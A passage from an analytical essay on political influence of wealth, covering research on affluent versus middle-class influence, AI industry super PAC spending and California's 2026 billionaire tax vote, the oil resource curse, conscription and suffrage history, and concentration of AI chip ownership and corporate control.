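| Middle in favour, rich against | 20 | 58 |
| Rich in favour, middle against | 40 | 67 |

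The rich got their way 98 times (53 percent) and the middle class 87 times (47 percent), which Branham and colleagues describe as nearly a coin flip.

The comparison makes the middle look stronger than it was, because the middle more often wanted no change, which is the usual outcome. If Congress had passed the same number of proposals at random, the rich would have won about 87 times and the middle about 98, the reverse of the actual result. The adoption rates show more directly that the rich had a real advantage, though they were far from dominant. Changes that only the rich wanted passed 37 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for changes that only the middle wanted.

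Changes that the poor and the middle class both wanted but the rich opposed passed 20 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for changes that only the rich wanted.

Winters claims that the rich hold a near-veto on taxes and wealth, but the data contain few disagreements on those subjects. Of the 19 economic changes that the middle wanted and the rich opposed, 16 failed. Of the 16 that the rich wanted and the middle opposed, 12 also failed. These figures suggest a system in which almost any change is hard to make, more than a veto held by the rich. Such a system still suits people who already have fortunes, since they mostly need to prevent change.

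### Influence and coincidence

Who has the influence may matter less if the middle class usually gets what the rich get. In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), Enns found that even where the middle class and the affluent support a policy to different degrees, policy ends up about where it would if politicians represented the middle class and ignored the affluent. The policies most popular with one group tend to be among the most popular with the other. He thinks this helps explain why the middle class does not revolt at the polls.

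Gilens replied in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* that getting what one wants by luck is different from having influence. He also doubted that policy matched middle-class wishes often enough to keep people satisfied. Enns answered with the weaker claim that the middle class should be about as satisfied as the affluent.

A middle class that agrees with the rich can get the policies it wants without having any power over them, like Dahl's roadside bystander, who orders cars to drive on the right and sees them do so. Its lack of power would show only if it wanted something else. Americans at the 50th and 90th income percentiles mostly live on wages, which may be one reason they agree. If AI left the richer group living on capital and the middle on state benefits, they would probably disagree much more about taxes, and the middle class could rely less on the rich happening to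 want the same policies.

### Whether the data can separate the groups

Across the 1,779 questions, support among middle-income people and support among the affluent have a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean they rise and fall exactly together. This makes it hard to tell which group's wishes politicians follow.

Bashir (2015) tested the method on artificial data in which average citizens had a true coefficient of about 0.4. He found that it estimated their influence as near zero in more than 20 percent of trials. Gilens replied that Bashir had kept only about 5 percent of his artificial datasets, and that his filter had favoured those in which average citizens had little apparent influence. When Gilens ran the simulation without the filter, and without reducing the outcomes to a yes or no, the near-zero result appeared less than 1 percent of the time. His reply greatly weakens the evidence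 from Bashir's simulation.

It does not deal with the correction for survey error. Gilens and Page estimated that part of the correlation came from errors that affected both groups' answers, and correcting for these lowered it from 0.94 to 0.78. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, shows that the results depend heavily on the size of this correction. He thinks Gilens and Page made it too large, and says nobody can know the true figure.

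Enns also criticises a method from Gilens's earlier work, which looked only at proposals on which two income groups differed by more than 10 points. This can produce Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each part of the data disappears when the parts are combined. An invented example shows how:

| | Passed when 30% of the poor were in favour | Passed when 60% of the poor were in favour |
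|---|---|---|
| Proposals the rich liked more than the poor did | 32 of 80 (40%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Proposals the rich liked less than the poor did | 4 of 20 (20%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| All proposals | 36 of 100 (36%) | 34 of 100 (34%) |

In each of the first two rows, more support from the poor raises the chance of adoption by 10 points. In the combined row, their support seems to make no difference. When Enns simulated a government that responded equally to rich and poor, Gilens's method produced coefficients of −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, compared with 0.02 and 0.46 in the real data.

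Enns concludes that these data cannot show whose wishes count, not that the government listens to everyone equally. He ran further simulations in which only one group had influence, and even after he removed the paradox, the data seemed to show that both groups did.

But his analysis does not settle why, in the real data as in the invented table, proposals were more likely to pass when the rich liked them more than the poor did. Enns is unsure whether this is an advantage for the affluent, because most of them may not support a proposal even when they like it more than the poor do. For example, 17 percent of the affluent supported a cut to Medicare, the health programme for older people, compared with 6 percent of the poor. He suggests that organised interests, politicians' own views or the very rich may be responsible for the pattern. If the very rich are responsible, plutocracy exists even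 though the data don't reveal it.

### The missing billionaires

Neither side in this argument has measured the influence of billionaires. Gilens and Page's "affluent" households are those at the 90th percentile, which earned about $146,000 a year in 2012 dollars. Enns points out that two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, could together earn about that much. Gilens and Page defend their measure with a 2011 survey in which the opinions of the top 2 percent of earners correlated at 0.91 with those of the top 10 percent, and at only 0.69 with those of the average respondent. But even the top 2 percent are mostly doctors, lawyers and managers.

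When Enns treated the public as one group and compared it with organised interests, both mattered. The coefficient was 3.11 for the public and 2.37 for business groups, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. These figures can't be compared with Gilens and Page's because they come from a different kind of equation. The result is more encouraging for democracy than the 2014 one, but it cannot show whether middle-income and poor people have much influence within the public.

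Lax, Phillips and Zelizer (2019), in *The Party or the Purse?*, examined 49 US Senate votes and concluded that earlier work had overstated the influence of the affluent by neglecting party. However, *Concentration of Campaign Contributions and the Impact of Wealth* reports that the wealthy's share of political contributions rose nearly fivefold, and that politicians who received more of this money were more likely to vote as the wealthy would want. The paper argues that the money caused the votes, but this is harder to establish than the association, because donors also choose politicians who already agree with them.

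Money may also affect who becomes a politician. According to PoliSciData's summary of *The Super Rich and the Rest* (Motolinia, Klašnja and Weschle, 2025), more legislators are wealthy where candidates face more pressure to raise money, and the very wealthy gain most. Wealthy legislators may then vote for the interests of the rich without anyone having to persuade them.

### Evidence from Europe

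Influence on policy is also unequal in some countries where elections are cheap, which suggests that campaign donations may not be the main cause. Private money matters much less in Germany than in the United States, but Elsässer, Hense and Schäfer found that German policy followed the opinions of the rich and not those of the poor. Schakel found a similar inequality in the Netherlands, and Mathisen in Norway.

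These results might mean that wealth influences politics mainly in other ways, such as through education, social contacts or who stands for office. They might also share the weaknesses of the American work. Enns lists Schakel and Mathisen among the researchers who looked only at proposals with a gap in support, and he wants scholars outside the United States to change their methods too.

Research on taxes and benefits in rich democracies is more hopeful. It finds that fiscal policy largely serves the middle class's economic interests, and that this has changed little as market incomes have become more unequal. This research measures interests rather than opinions, and people can oppose policies that would benefit them, so a government can serve the middle class's interests while ignoring many of its opinions.

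### California's Propositions 40 and 42

Proposition 40 would have imposed a one-time tax of 5 percent on the wealth of Californians worth more than $1 billion, mostly to pay for health care. Voters rejected it by 52.8 percent to 47.2 percent, according to Hwang's *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax* (2026). Opponents spent $378 million, more than ten times as much as supporters. One opposition committee raised over $333 million, including large donations from Google co-founder Sergey Brin and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026).

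The health workers' union behind the tax expected it to raise $100 billion. If that was right, opponents spent about 0.4 percent of what the tax would have cost billionaires. The spending would have been worthwhile for billionaires as a group if it raised the chance of defeating the tax by even half a percentage point. The $100 billion came to about $2,500 for each Californian, but nobody could expect a $100 donation to change the result, so most people had little reason to give. A few billionaires can pay for a whole campaign themselves, which is the advantage that Winters describes.

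It is much less clear whether the money decided the vote. About 3 voters in 100 would have had to switch sides for the tax to pass, and a campaign that large may have moved that many. But Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, and the state's largest teachers' union also opposed the tax. Opponents argued that billionaires would leave and the state would lose their income tax payments, which might have convinced Californians even without such a large campaign.

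Voters had no general objection to taxing the rich. On the same ballot, Californians indefinitely extended a higher tax on individual incomes above $371,000. Washington voters upheld a 9.9 percent tax on household income over $1 million, and the legislatures of Hawaii, Maine and Rhode Island passed new taxes on million-dollar incomes in 2026. These results could mean that people are more willing to tax income than assets, or that the income taxes passed because opponents spent far less against them.

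Proposition 42, which billionaires backed as a countermeasure, bars the state from taxing people's financial assets in the future. It led by 51.6 percent to 48.4 percent on November 9, and ABC News had reported by November 20 that voters had narrowly approved it. Its effects could last longer than the defeat of Proposition 40 because the legislature cannot override it.

### AI money in the 2026 midterms

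A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited money if it does not coordinate with candidates. The AI industry funded two networks of them. One, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules in place of state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another major donor. The other, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, whose chief executive gave the network $1 million.

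Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The most they spent on a competitive general-election race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

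The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th District. Leading the Future opposed Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First supported him. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million and Public First about $15 million, a total of roughly $23 million. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found $21.3 million in federal records. Neither explains the difference, which may come from rounding or from what each counted. If Sledge's total and Stan's figure for Leading the Future are both right, Public First spent about $13 million. Bores lost even though, on either count, over 60 percent of the AI money was spent supporting him.

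That result was not much of a victory for Leading the Future. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

### What election results can show

Measuring power in Dahl's sense requires knowing how each vote would have gone without the spending, and an election result cannot show that.

Suppose a super PAC backs 20 candidates in safe seats, each of whom would have a 98 percent chance of winning without its help. Nearly all of them will win, but the money will have had almost no effect. Suppose it also backs one underdog and raises that candidate's chance from 20 to 35 percent. The money had its largest effect in this race, even though the underdog will probably lose.

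The AI networks spent in this uneven way. Sledge reports that by late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. A high success rate in such seats would be weak evidence of its influence.

The defeats do not show that money is useless either, because nobody can tell from them how the two candidates would have done without AI money. In New York, spending on each side may have partly offset spending on the other. In South Carolina, Graham was a Republican running in a year when Democrats did well nationally. Voters also felt strongly about data centres, which they rejected in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same night.

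Of the two cases, California offers somewhat better evidence that money matters, because the spending was one-sided and the vote was close, but the governor's opposition could account for the margin. The two cases do show that AI companies and their investors cannot win elections through spending alone when voters have noticed the issue and dislike what the companies want.

### Lobbying and control of the agenda

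Companies' political spending can also influence policy after the campaign is over. A candidate who was certain to win may still take a donor's call, and a super PAC can influence politicians it never spends money on. Sledge describes the AI networks as copying a cryptocurrency super PAC that built up a huge fund, punished a few opponents and rewarded friends in both parties. A state legislator who watched Leading the Future spend $8.1 million against Bores might decide not to write an AI bill, and that decision wouldn't show up in any election result. But Bores lost to another supporter of AI safety, which may equally have persuaded some legislators that the issue is popular.

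Lobbying works best where few people are watching. A subsidy that costs each of 100 million taxpayers $1 can give one company $100 million, and only the company has a reason to hire a lobbyist. Gilens and Page say their data contain too few such cases, because polling organisations seldom ask about a tax break for one firm. On the larger issues they studied, interest groups mostly tried to prevent change. Where at least one group took a side, most groups opposed the proposal in 55 percent of cases and supported it in 36 percent. Gilens and Page also cite a study of 98 disputes in Congress that found only a modest tendency for the side with more resources to win. Many interests, though, have no lobbyist to represent them.

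Control of the agenda can matter more than any single vote. Gilens and Page note that the failed proposals in their data include some that Congress rejected and some it never considered, and they cannot tell which are which. Newsom tried to negotiate Proposition 40 off the ballot. The union took the tax to voters anyway, which required enough money and members to run a statewide campaign.

*What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies' main demand is one national framework to replace state rules. They say 50 different sets of rules would slow development and help China. They may be right, but a national framework would also stop states from acting when Congress does not, and would let the companies concentrate their lobbying in one place. The Senate removed a provision of this kind before the 2026 campaign, despite the industry's support.

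Proposition 42 has already moved a decision in this way, by barring California's elected legislators from taxing billionaires' financial assets. Californians still have more control of the agenda than the members of Dahl's imaginary association, because they can repeal the ban with another ballot measure. The union has said it plans to try again in 2028.

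## Has democracy depended on the need for workers, taxpayers and soldiers?

Money buys less influence over a government that fears losing something only ordinary people can supply. Acemoglu and Robinson's bargaining model rests on fears of this kind. We can check it against history by asking whether rulers shared less power when they could do without people's taxes, and more when they needed soldiers or expected a revolt.

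### Oil and the need for taxes

A ruler with oil can pay for a state without taxing its people, so oil states come closest to an experiment in governing without taxpayers. Michael Ross, a political scientist who has led much of the research on them, found that across 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, those that depended more on oil exports moved less towards democracy. A country as dependent on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait scored about 1.5 points lower on a ten-point scale of democracy than would be expected from its other characteristics.

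Exports of food and other crops, which employ far more people, did no such harm, which fits the idea that being needed protects people. The evidence on taxes is weaker. Controlling for the share of government revenue that came from personal and company taxes reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 17 percent, so most of the effect must come from something else, such as spending on patronage or security forces.

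Comparisons between countries can mislead, because countries such as Kuwait and Denmark differ in much besides oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) followed countries over time, using data from 1800 to 2006. They found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic as their resource income rose. Among 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, higher resource income went with less democracy in 8 and more democracy in 19, while the other 26 showed no clear relationship.

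Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that from 1940 to 1980, oil producers became democracies at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, the other countries did so at more than twice the rate of oil producers, and at five times the rate of those producing at least $500 of oil per person. As late as 1949, only four countries produced $100 worth of oil per person a year. Foreign companies kept much of the profit until the 1970s, when governments seized the oilfields or forced better terms. By one estimate, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974.

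They also object to counting the 53 countries without a comparison group. Many oil states did become more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil went much further.

The timing supports the theory about taxpayers, because oil seems to have mattered only once the money reached governments. But the estimated effect is fairly small and depends on when the change is assumed to have happened. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if the change came in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it came in 1984. Andersen and Ross think both figures are too low because they include democracies, which oil does not seem to harm.

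Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, think that any harm oil does to democracy is mostly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Oil producers in Latin America became democratic, and so did Indonesia. Smith and Waldner also suspect survivorship bias, because a list of today's countries includes only states that survived, and oil may have helped some tiny monarchies survive.

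Both sides find support for the claim that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. Ross (2015) concludes this in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, and Schmoll and Swenson find substantial evidence for it in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, although they see no consensus that a general resource curse exists. There is much less evidence that oil destroys democracies.

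### Norway and other democracies that found oil

Norway was a full democracy long before it found oil. According to VoxEU, this is the clearest difference between Norway and oil exporters such as Iran, Libya and Nigeria. When the oil money arrived, Norway's elected politicians already had to answer to voters, courts and a capable civil service.

Other countries fit this explanation. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, compared each of 12 countries where oil discoveries had peaked with a weighted mix of countries that had looked similar beforehand but had no such discoveries. Democracy scores were about 8 percent lower on average than in the comparison mix, but India and Colombia, which had already been highly democratic, showed no significant change. The University of Sussex's *Resource curse or resource blessing* reports on a study of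 1,255 leaders in 158 countries between 1950 and 2010, which found that large oil discoveries made leaders safer in office only where democracy was weak.

Guyana is a harder test, because its democracy was fragile when ExxonMobil found oil there in 2015. The national budget more than quadrupled between 2020 and 2025. The governing party delayed an election it was legally required to hold, lost it in March 2020, and took five months to concede. *Ballots over Barrels* (Swenson and Schmoll, 2026) attributes this to ethnic division and winner-take-all politics that long predate the discovery of oil. The opposition eventually took office, but most of the oil money has arrived since then, so it is too early to say that Guyana's democracy has withstood it.

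These cases are encouraging for rich countries, most of which will be democracies when automation arrives. But the governments of India, Colombia and Norway still needed their people, so none of the three shows that democratic institutions can survive when citizens lose the leverage that comes from being needed.

### Soldiers and taxes on the rich

Mass armies gave ordinary people a different claim on the state. Scheve and Stasavage (2010) argue in *The Conscription of Wealth* that mobilising for mass warfare led to demands for higher taxes on the wealthy. The steep wartime rise in the top American income tax rate is one example. Scheve and Stasavage's work on the First World War covered eight countries, according to the Russell Sage Foundation's *The Conscription of Wealth*. Michigan Radio reports that they later studied two centuries of tax data from 20 countries.

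*Taxing the Rich* found little sign that democratisation by itself produced high taxes on the rich, according to a review in EuropeNow. This is awkward for Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, in which elites resist democracy because they expect poor voters to tax them. Voters may have gained in other ways, for example through public schools paid for by taxes on everyone.

Scheve and Stasavage explain taxes on the rich by fairness more than by threats. If the state takes poor men's labour and perhaps their lives, people think it should take rich men's money too. Canadians for Tax Fairness, summarising their book, says this argument has lost its force because modern wars need fewer soldiers. An army of machines would remove the argument's basis entirely. But Scheve and Stasavage argue more broadly that people support such taxes when they think the state has unfairly favoured the wealthy. Citizens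 could make that case against AI companies that had received public money or special exemptions, even if no one had been sent to war.

The rich can also resist taxation. Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, used data from up to 18 countries and found that mass warfare raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent it. If they are right, AI could weaken ordinary people in two ways, by making soldiers unnecessary and by making the owners of machines richer.

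This evidence is about taxes, but the link between soldiers and votes is weaker. Prussia conscripted its men for a century while giving the rich far more weight in its elections. Across 105 countries between 1985 and 1995, those with a larger share of their workforce in the armed forces tended to become less democratic, perhaps because a government can use a big army against its own people.

When Britain stopped calling men up in 1960 and the United States in 1973, people lost one kind of leverage over their governments. Neither country took away their vote, though both still needed workers and taxpayers. The top American income tax rate fell from 70 percent in 1973 to 28 percent in 1988, but there were many reasons for this besides the end of conscription.

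### Revolution, strikes and the vote

The threat of revolution is hard to measure, because if it works, no revolution happens. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, got round this by looking at revolutions abroad, which could frighten a government and encourage its opponents. They studied 12 Western European countries between 1820 and 1938 with an equation of this form:

Vₜ = θVₜ₋₁ + βRₜ + other influences

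V is the percentage of men who could vote, t is the year, and R is the number of major revolutionary events elsewhere in Europe. They estimated β at almost 2, so one extra event went with an increase of nearly 2 percentage points in V. With θ at about 0.94, the effect of a single event fades by 6 percent a year. They also report a long-run effect of about 30 points, or roughly 2/(1 − 0.94), which is where the total increase would settle if there were an extra revolutionary event every year.

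In a larger group of about 20 countries, an extra event raised the odds of a voting reform by 75 percent. A 5 percent chance of reform in a given year, for example, would rise to about 8.4 percent.

Denmark shows how this could work. In March 1848 its king could follow daily news of the revolutions spreading across central Europe. On March 18, with a restless crowd outside his palace, he promised reforms that included giving more people the vote.

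Liberal ideas might have caused both the revolutions and the reforms. Aidt and Jensen checked this by counting each country's liberal writers, at home and in exile, and the result held. They also calculate that unmeasured differences between countries would have to matter 2.5 to 5.9 times as much as the measured ones to fully account for the result. Still, European revolutions came in waves, and country and year alone predict 98 percent of the variation in their simplest measure of the threat of revolution. That measure can therefore barely separate the effect of fear of revolution from the effect of anything else that swept Europe in 1848, though a measure that gives more weight to nearby revolutions does somewhat better.

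The evidence that workers won the vote by threatening to stop work is weaker. A 2007 study by Kim linked strikes to voting reforms in 12 Western European countries between 1880 and the Second World War. Aidt and Jensen report that the link does not hold up after allowing for lasting differences between countries or for events that affected all of them at once. They also cite Collier's account, in which the Russian Revolution of 1917 intensified working-class pressure in Germany, Belgium, Sweden and Finland, giving elites more to fear than lost production.

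### Why pensioners do well

Retired people are a counterexample to the theory. They don't work or fight, and many receive more from the state than they pay in tax. Yet rich democracies spend heavily on their pensions and health care, and politicians are afraid to cut either.

Defenders of the theory can reply that pensioners have allies who do have leverage. To see why, suppose people in a simple pension system work from 20 to 65 and live to 80, so there are three workers for each pensioner. Each worker pays in $5,000 a year, and each pensioner receives $15,000.

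| Worker's age | Still to pay | Still to receive |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $225,000 | $225,000 |
| 40 | $125,000 | $225,000 |
| 60 | $25,000 | $225,000 |

Ignoring interest, a 20-year-old breaks even by keeping the pension system, and everyone older gains, provided it lasts. Workers who defend pensions are defending their own future income. Without pensions, many would also have to support their parents. Few Americans in Gilens's survey data, rich or poor, supported cutting Medicare, which fits this explanation.

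Unemployed people of working age can vote too, but they usually get less generous treatment than pensioners. This may be because few workers expect to be out of work for decades, so workers have less reason to defend unemployment benefits. But pensioners are also more numerous and vote more often, and many people feel that pensioners have earned their benefits. The comparison therefore can't show that pensioners do better because they have allies with leverage.

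The reply about allies could also be used to explain any outcome, because almost any group has a friend or relative who works. Testing it requires a prediction of when the allies would stop helping. The pension example suggests they would stop once they no longer expected to need the benefit themselves. Workers expect to become pensioners, but the owner of a large fortune does not expect to live on a basic income. An alliance like the pensioners' would therefore be much harder to form if only owners and a few officials had leverage.

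### Votes for people with little to withhold

Britain's voting reform of 1918 partly supports the view that democracy has depended on the need for soldiers. It gave the vote to nearly all men over 21. Men who had served in the war could vote from the age of 19, while conscientious objectors lost the vote for five years. These last two rules suggest that Parliament was rewarding military service.

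Other parts of the law fit the theory badly. Women could vote only if they were at least 30 and they or their husbands met a property test. This left out most of the young women who had worked in munitions factories, although the army had depended on their shells. The law also ended the ban on voting by people on poor relief, who had neither work nor taxes to withhold.

People on poor relief may have benefited from a reform that politicians designed mainly for soldiers and workers. That would support the reply about allies, but it would also show that people can gain rights without leverage of their own. People on poor relief have kept those rights ever since. Once a country treats voting as every adult's right, a politician who wants to exclude one group has to attack a principle that protects all the others.

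Aidt and Jensen's results cannot establish how far this goes, because their evidence is about men who might have joined a revolution. They deliberately left women's suffrage out of their measure.

### Research on AI and democracy

Recent work on AI focuses more on the growing power of capital than on whether rulers need people. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) finds that current models differ widely on which jobs are vulnerable, and that most people seem optimistic about AI's overall effect even though many fear for their own jobs. It argues that AI's need for computing power has already concentrated capital and given technology companies more reason to try to capture their regulators.

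In this account, democracy could come under strain while nearly everyone still has a job. The disagreement about jobs also gives groups less reason to organise while they have leverage, because they don't know whether they will lose it.

Timcke (2025) makes a similar argument in the opinion piece *AI, Inequality, and Democratic Backsliding*. He thinks the fear of AI misinformation distracts from who owns the technology and how that changes the balance between labour and capital. He wants governments to tax hiring and training workers no more heavily than investment in equipment and software, so that firms have less reason to replace people. This would preserve some of workers' leverage as well as their incomes, but only while people can still do the work at a competitive cost.

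Neither work measures what happens to a democracy when its government stops needing people, because no country has yet been in that position.

### From some people to nearly everyone

In the Gulf monarchies of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners do most of the work and have no say in government. The state needs these workers as a group, but it can deport any who cause trouble. Being needed is therefore not enough to give people power if they cannot organise. Citizens are much less necessary to production and live far better, but they too have little power over their rulers.

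Even these monarchies depend on millions of workers, on customers abroad and on foreign military protection. Applying the results from oil states to full automation also goes far beyond the range of the data. In the research covering 1971 to 1997, each additional dollar of oil did less harm to democracy in countries that already had a lot of oil, so a simple projection could overstate the danger.

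The historical cases could also understate the risk to democracy. A pensioner's vote is safe partly because workers, soldiers and officials would object if a government took it away, and in an automated state there might be few such people left. Citizens of an oil state can seek help from foreign democracies or move to a country that wants their labour. If AI made people unnecessary everywhere at about the same time, fewer governments would have a reason to accept migrants.

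## Who owns and who controls AI companies and computing power now

The ruler of an oil state becomes independent of taxpayers by controlling the wells. For AI, the closest equivalents are the chips, the models that run on them, and the votes that decide who manages the companies. In late 2026 a few companies owned most of the chips, while models nearly as good as the best were free to download. A few founders and trustees controlled most of the leading developers.

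### Chips and data centres

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter of the world total, equivalent to roughly 5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Chinese companies together had just over 5 percent. That figure leaves out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, though Epoch AI doubts that smuggling could close much of the gap.

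The companies that own the chips are often not the ones that build the best models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for the five leading developers in December 2025:

| Developer | Computing power used (H100 equivalents) | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | Google |
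| Anthropic | 1.2 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta | 1.0 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | SpaceX |

The estimates are rough, and DeepMind's true figure could be from 1 million to 2.5 million. Together the five used about 6 million, which is about 30 percent of the world's total if Google's 5 million is a quarter of it. Much of the rest is used to serve other cloud customers or to choose which advertisements and posts people see.

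OpenAI and Anthropic therefore depend on computing power rented from other companies, some of which compete with them. In May 2026 Anthropic announced agreements for computing power with Amazon, with Google and Broadcom, and with SpaceX. The SpaceX contract is worth $1.25 billion a month, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Renting from several companies makes it harder for any one of them to dictate terms.

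Whether or not AI is a natural monopoly, few companies can afford to compete at this scale. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic has about $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 2026.

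American export controls also keep Chinese companies short of chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. In November 2026 the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies, which makes it harder for those companies to rent computing power too. American officials, as well as American companies, help decide who can compete.

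### The best models and the open ones

Three companies were at or near the frontier in October 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first place on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon was closer to the top than any Gemini model had been since February. Microsoft and Amazon own enormous numbers of chips, but their in-house developers have trailed, so owning chips is evidently not enough to reach the frontier.

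Other companies publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far each one trails closed models by finding the date when a publicly available closed model first reached its score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

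Other measures give similar results. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. Barry reports a lag of six to seven months in computer security in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. None of these figures counts models that companies have not released. If a company uses a new model privately for three months before selling it, its real lead is three months longer than the measured one.

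Businesses are already using open models. In a November 2026 report, the Republican chairs of two US House committees named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among American companies that had adopted Chinese open models, and called the trend a security risk. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that the best open models can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich. Companies outside China also release open models. The French company Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 model in October, and Amazon released the weights of Ergo on December 1.

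Nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, whereas Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours.

But a large open model is of little use without chips to run it, and most users have to rent chips from the companies that own them. Moonshot and Amazon could also choose not to release their next models openly.

AI know-how has spread to China, but investment and revenue remain much higher in the United States. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that the best Chinese model was only 2.7 percent behind the best American one, although private investment in AI was 23 times higher in the United States. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI.

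### How a small stake can carry most of the votes

A company can separate control rights from income rights by giving some shares extra votes. Suppose a founder owns a fraction x of a company in shares with k votes each, and everyone else's shares have one vote. The founder's share of the votes is:

v = kx / (kx + 1 − x)

If a company has 100 shares and the founder owns 10 that carry ten votes each, the founder has 100 votes and the other shareholders, with one vote a share, have 90. The founder controls about 53 percent of the votes but receives 10 percent of the profits. A founder with ten votes a share has a majority after owning more than one eleventh of the company.

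Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13 percent of Meta and controls about 60 percent of its votes, according to *Elon Musk's Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX* (2026). Those figures are consistent with his shares carrying ten votes each and all others carrying one. Before SpaceX's listing, Elon Musk had 85.1 percent of its votes. investingLive (2026) reports that he held 93.6 percent of the ten-vote shares and 12.3 percent of the ordinary shares.

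Anthropic went public in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single share, held jointly by the seven co-founders, that carries 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote but no right to profits. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares, and that the seven founders' ordinary shares together make up roughly a tenth of the company.

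The founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their stakes. With ten-vote shares alone, going from 10 percent of the company to 2 percent would cut their votes from 53 percent to 17 percent. The special share lets them keep their majority, and Lichtenberg notes that a founder can give away up to 98 percent of their stake and still have a say in how the founders use that share.

Share structures that give founders extra votes are becoming more common. In 2025, 41 percent of companies that listed in the United States had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10 percent over the previous 45 years. Companies say this lets founders plan for the long term, while critics say it makes founders less accountable (Fortune, 2026). An AI company's founders could use this freedom from investors to delay a dangerous model, or to release one that worried everyone else.

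### Who can appoint and remove the boards

| Company | Who chooses most of the directors |
|---|---|
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Holders of ten-vote shares, chiefly Musk |
| Meta | Shareholders, with most votes held by Zuckerberg |
| Alphabet, which owns Google | Shareholders, with extra votes for founders and insiders |
| OpenAI | The non-profit OpenAI Foundation |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust |

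Among the heads of leading AI companies, Musk has the firmest control. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives holders of the ten-vote shares the right to elect a majority of the board, and only those holders can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman, according to Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*. SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026, after xAI had bought the social network X. Musk therefore controls a leading AI developer, some of the largest data centres, a satellite internet network and a major channel for political news.

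OpenAI and Anthropic instead let bodies with a public mission choose their directors. At OpenAI, that body is the foundation. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general said the foundation would have sole power to appoint and remove the company's directors. Not For Private Gain, a group critical of the restructuring, reads the final terms as giving the foundation sole power to appoint directors but not sole power to remove them. The directors may not consider shareholders' profits when deciding on safety and security, and a foundation committee can halt the release of a model.

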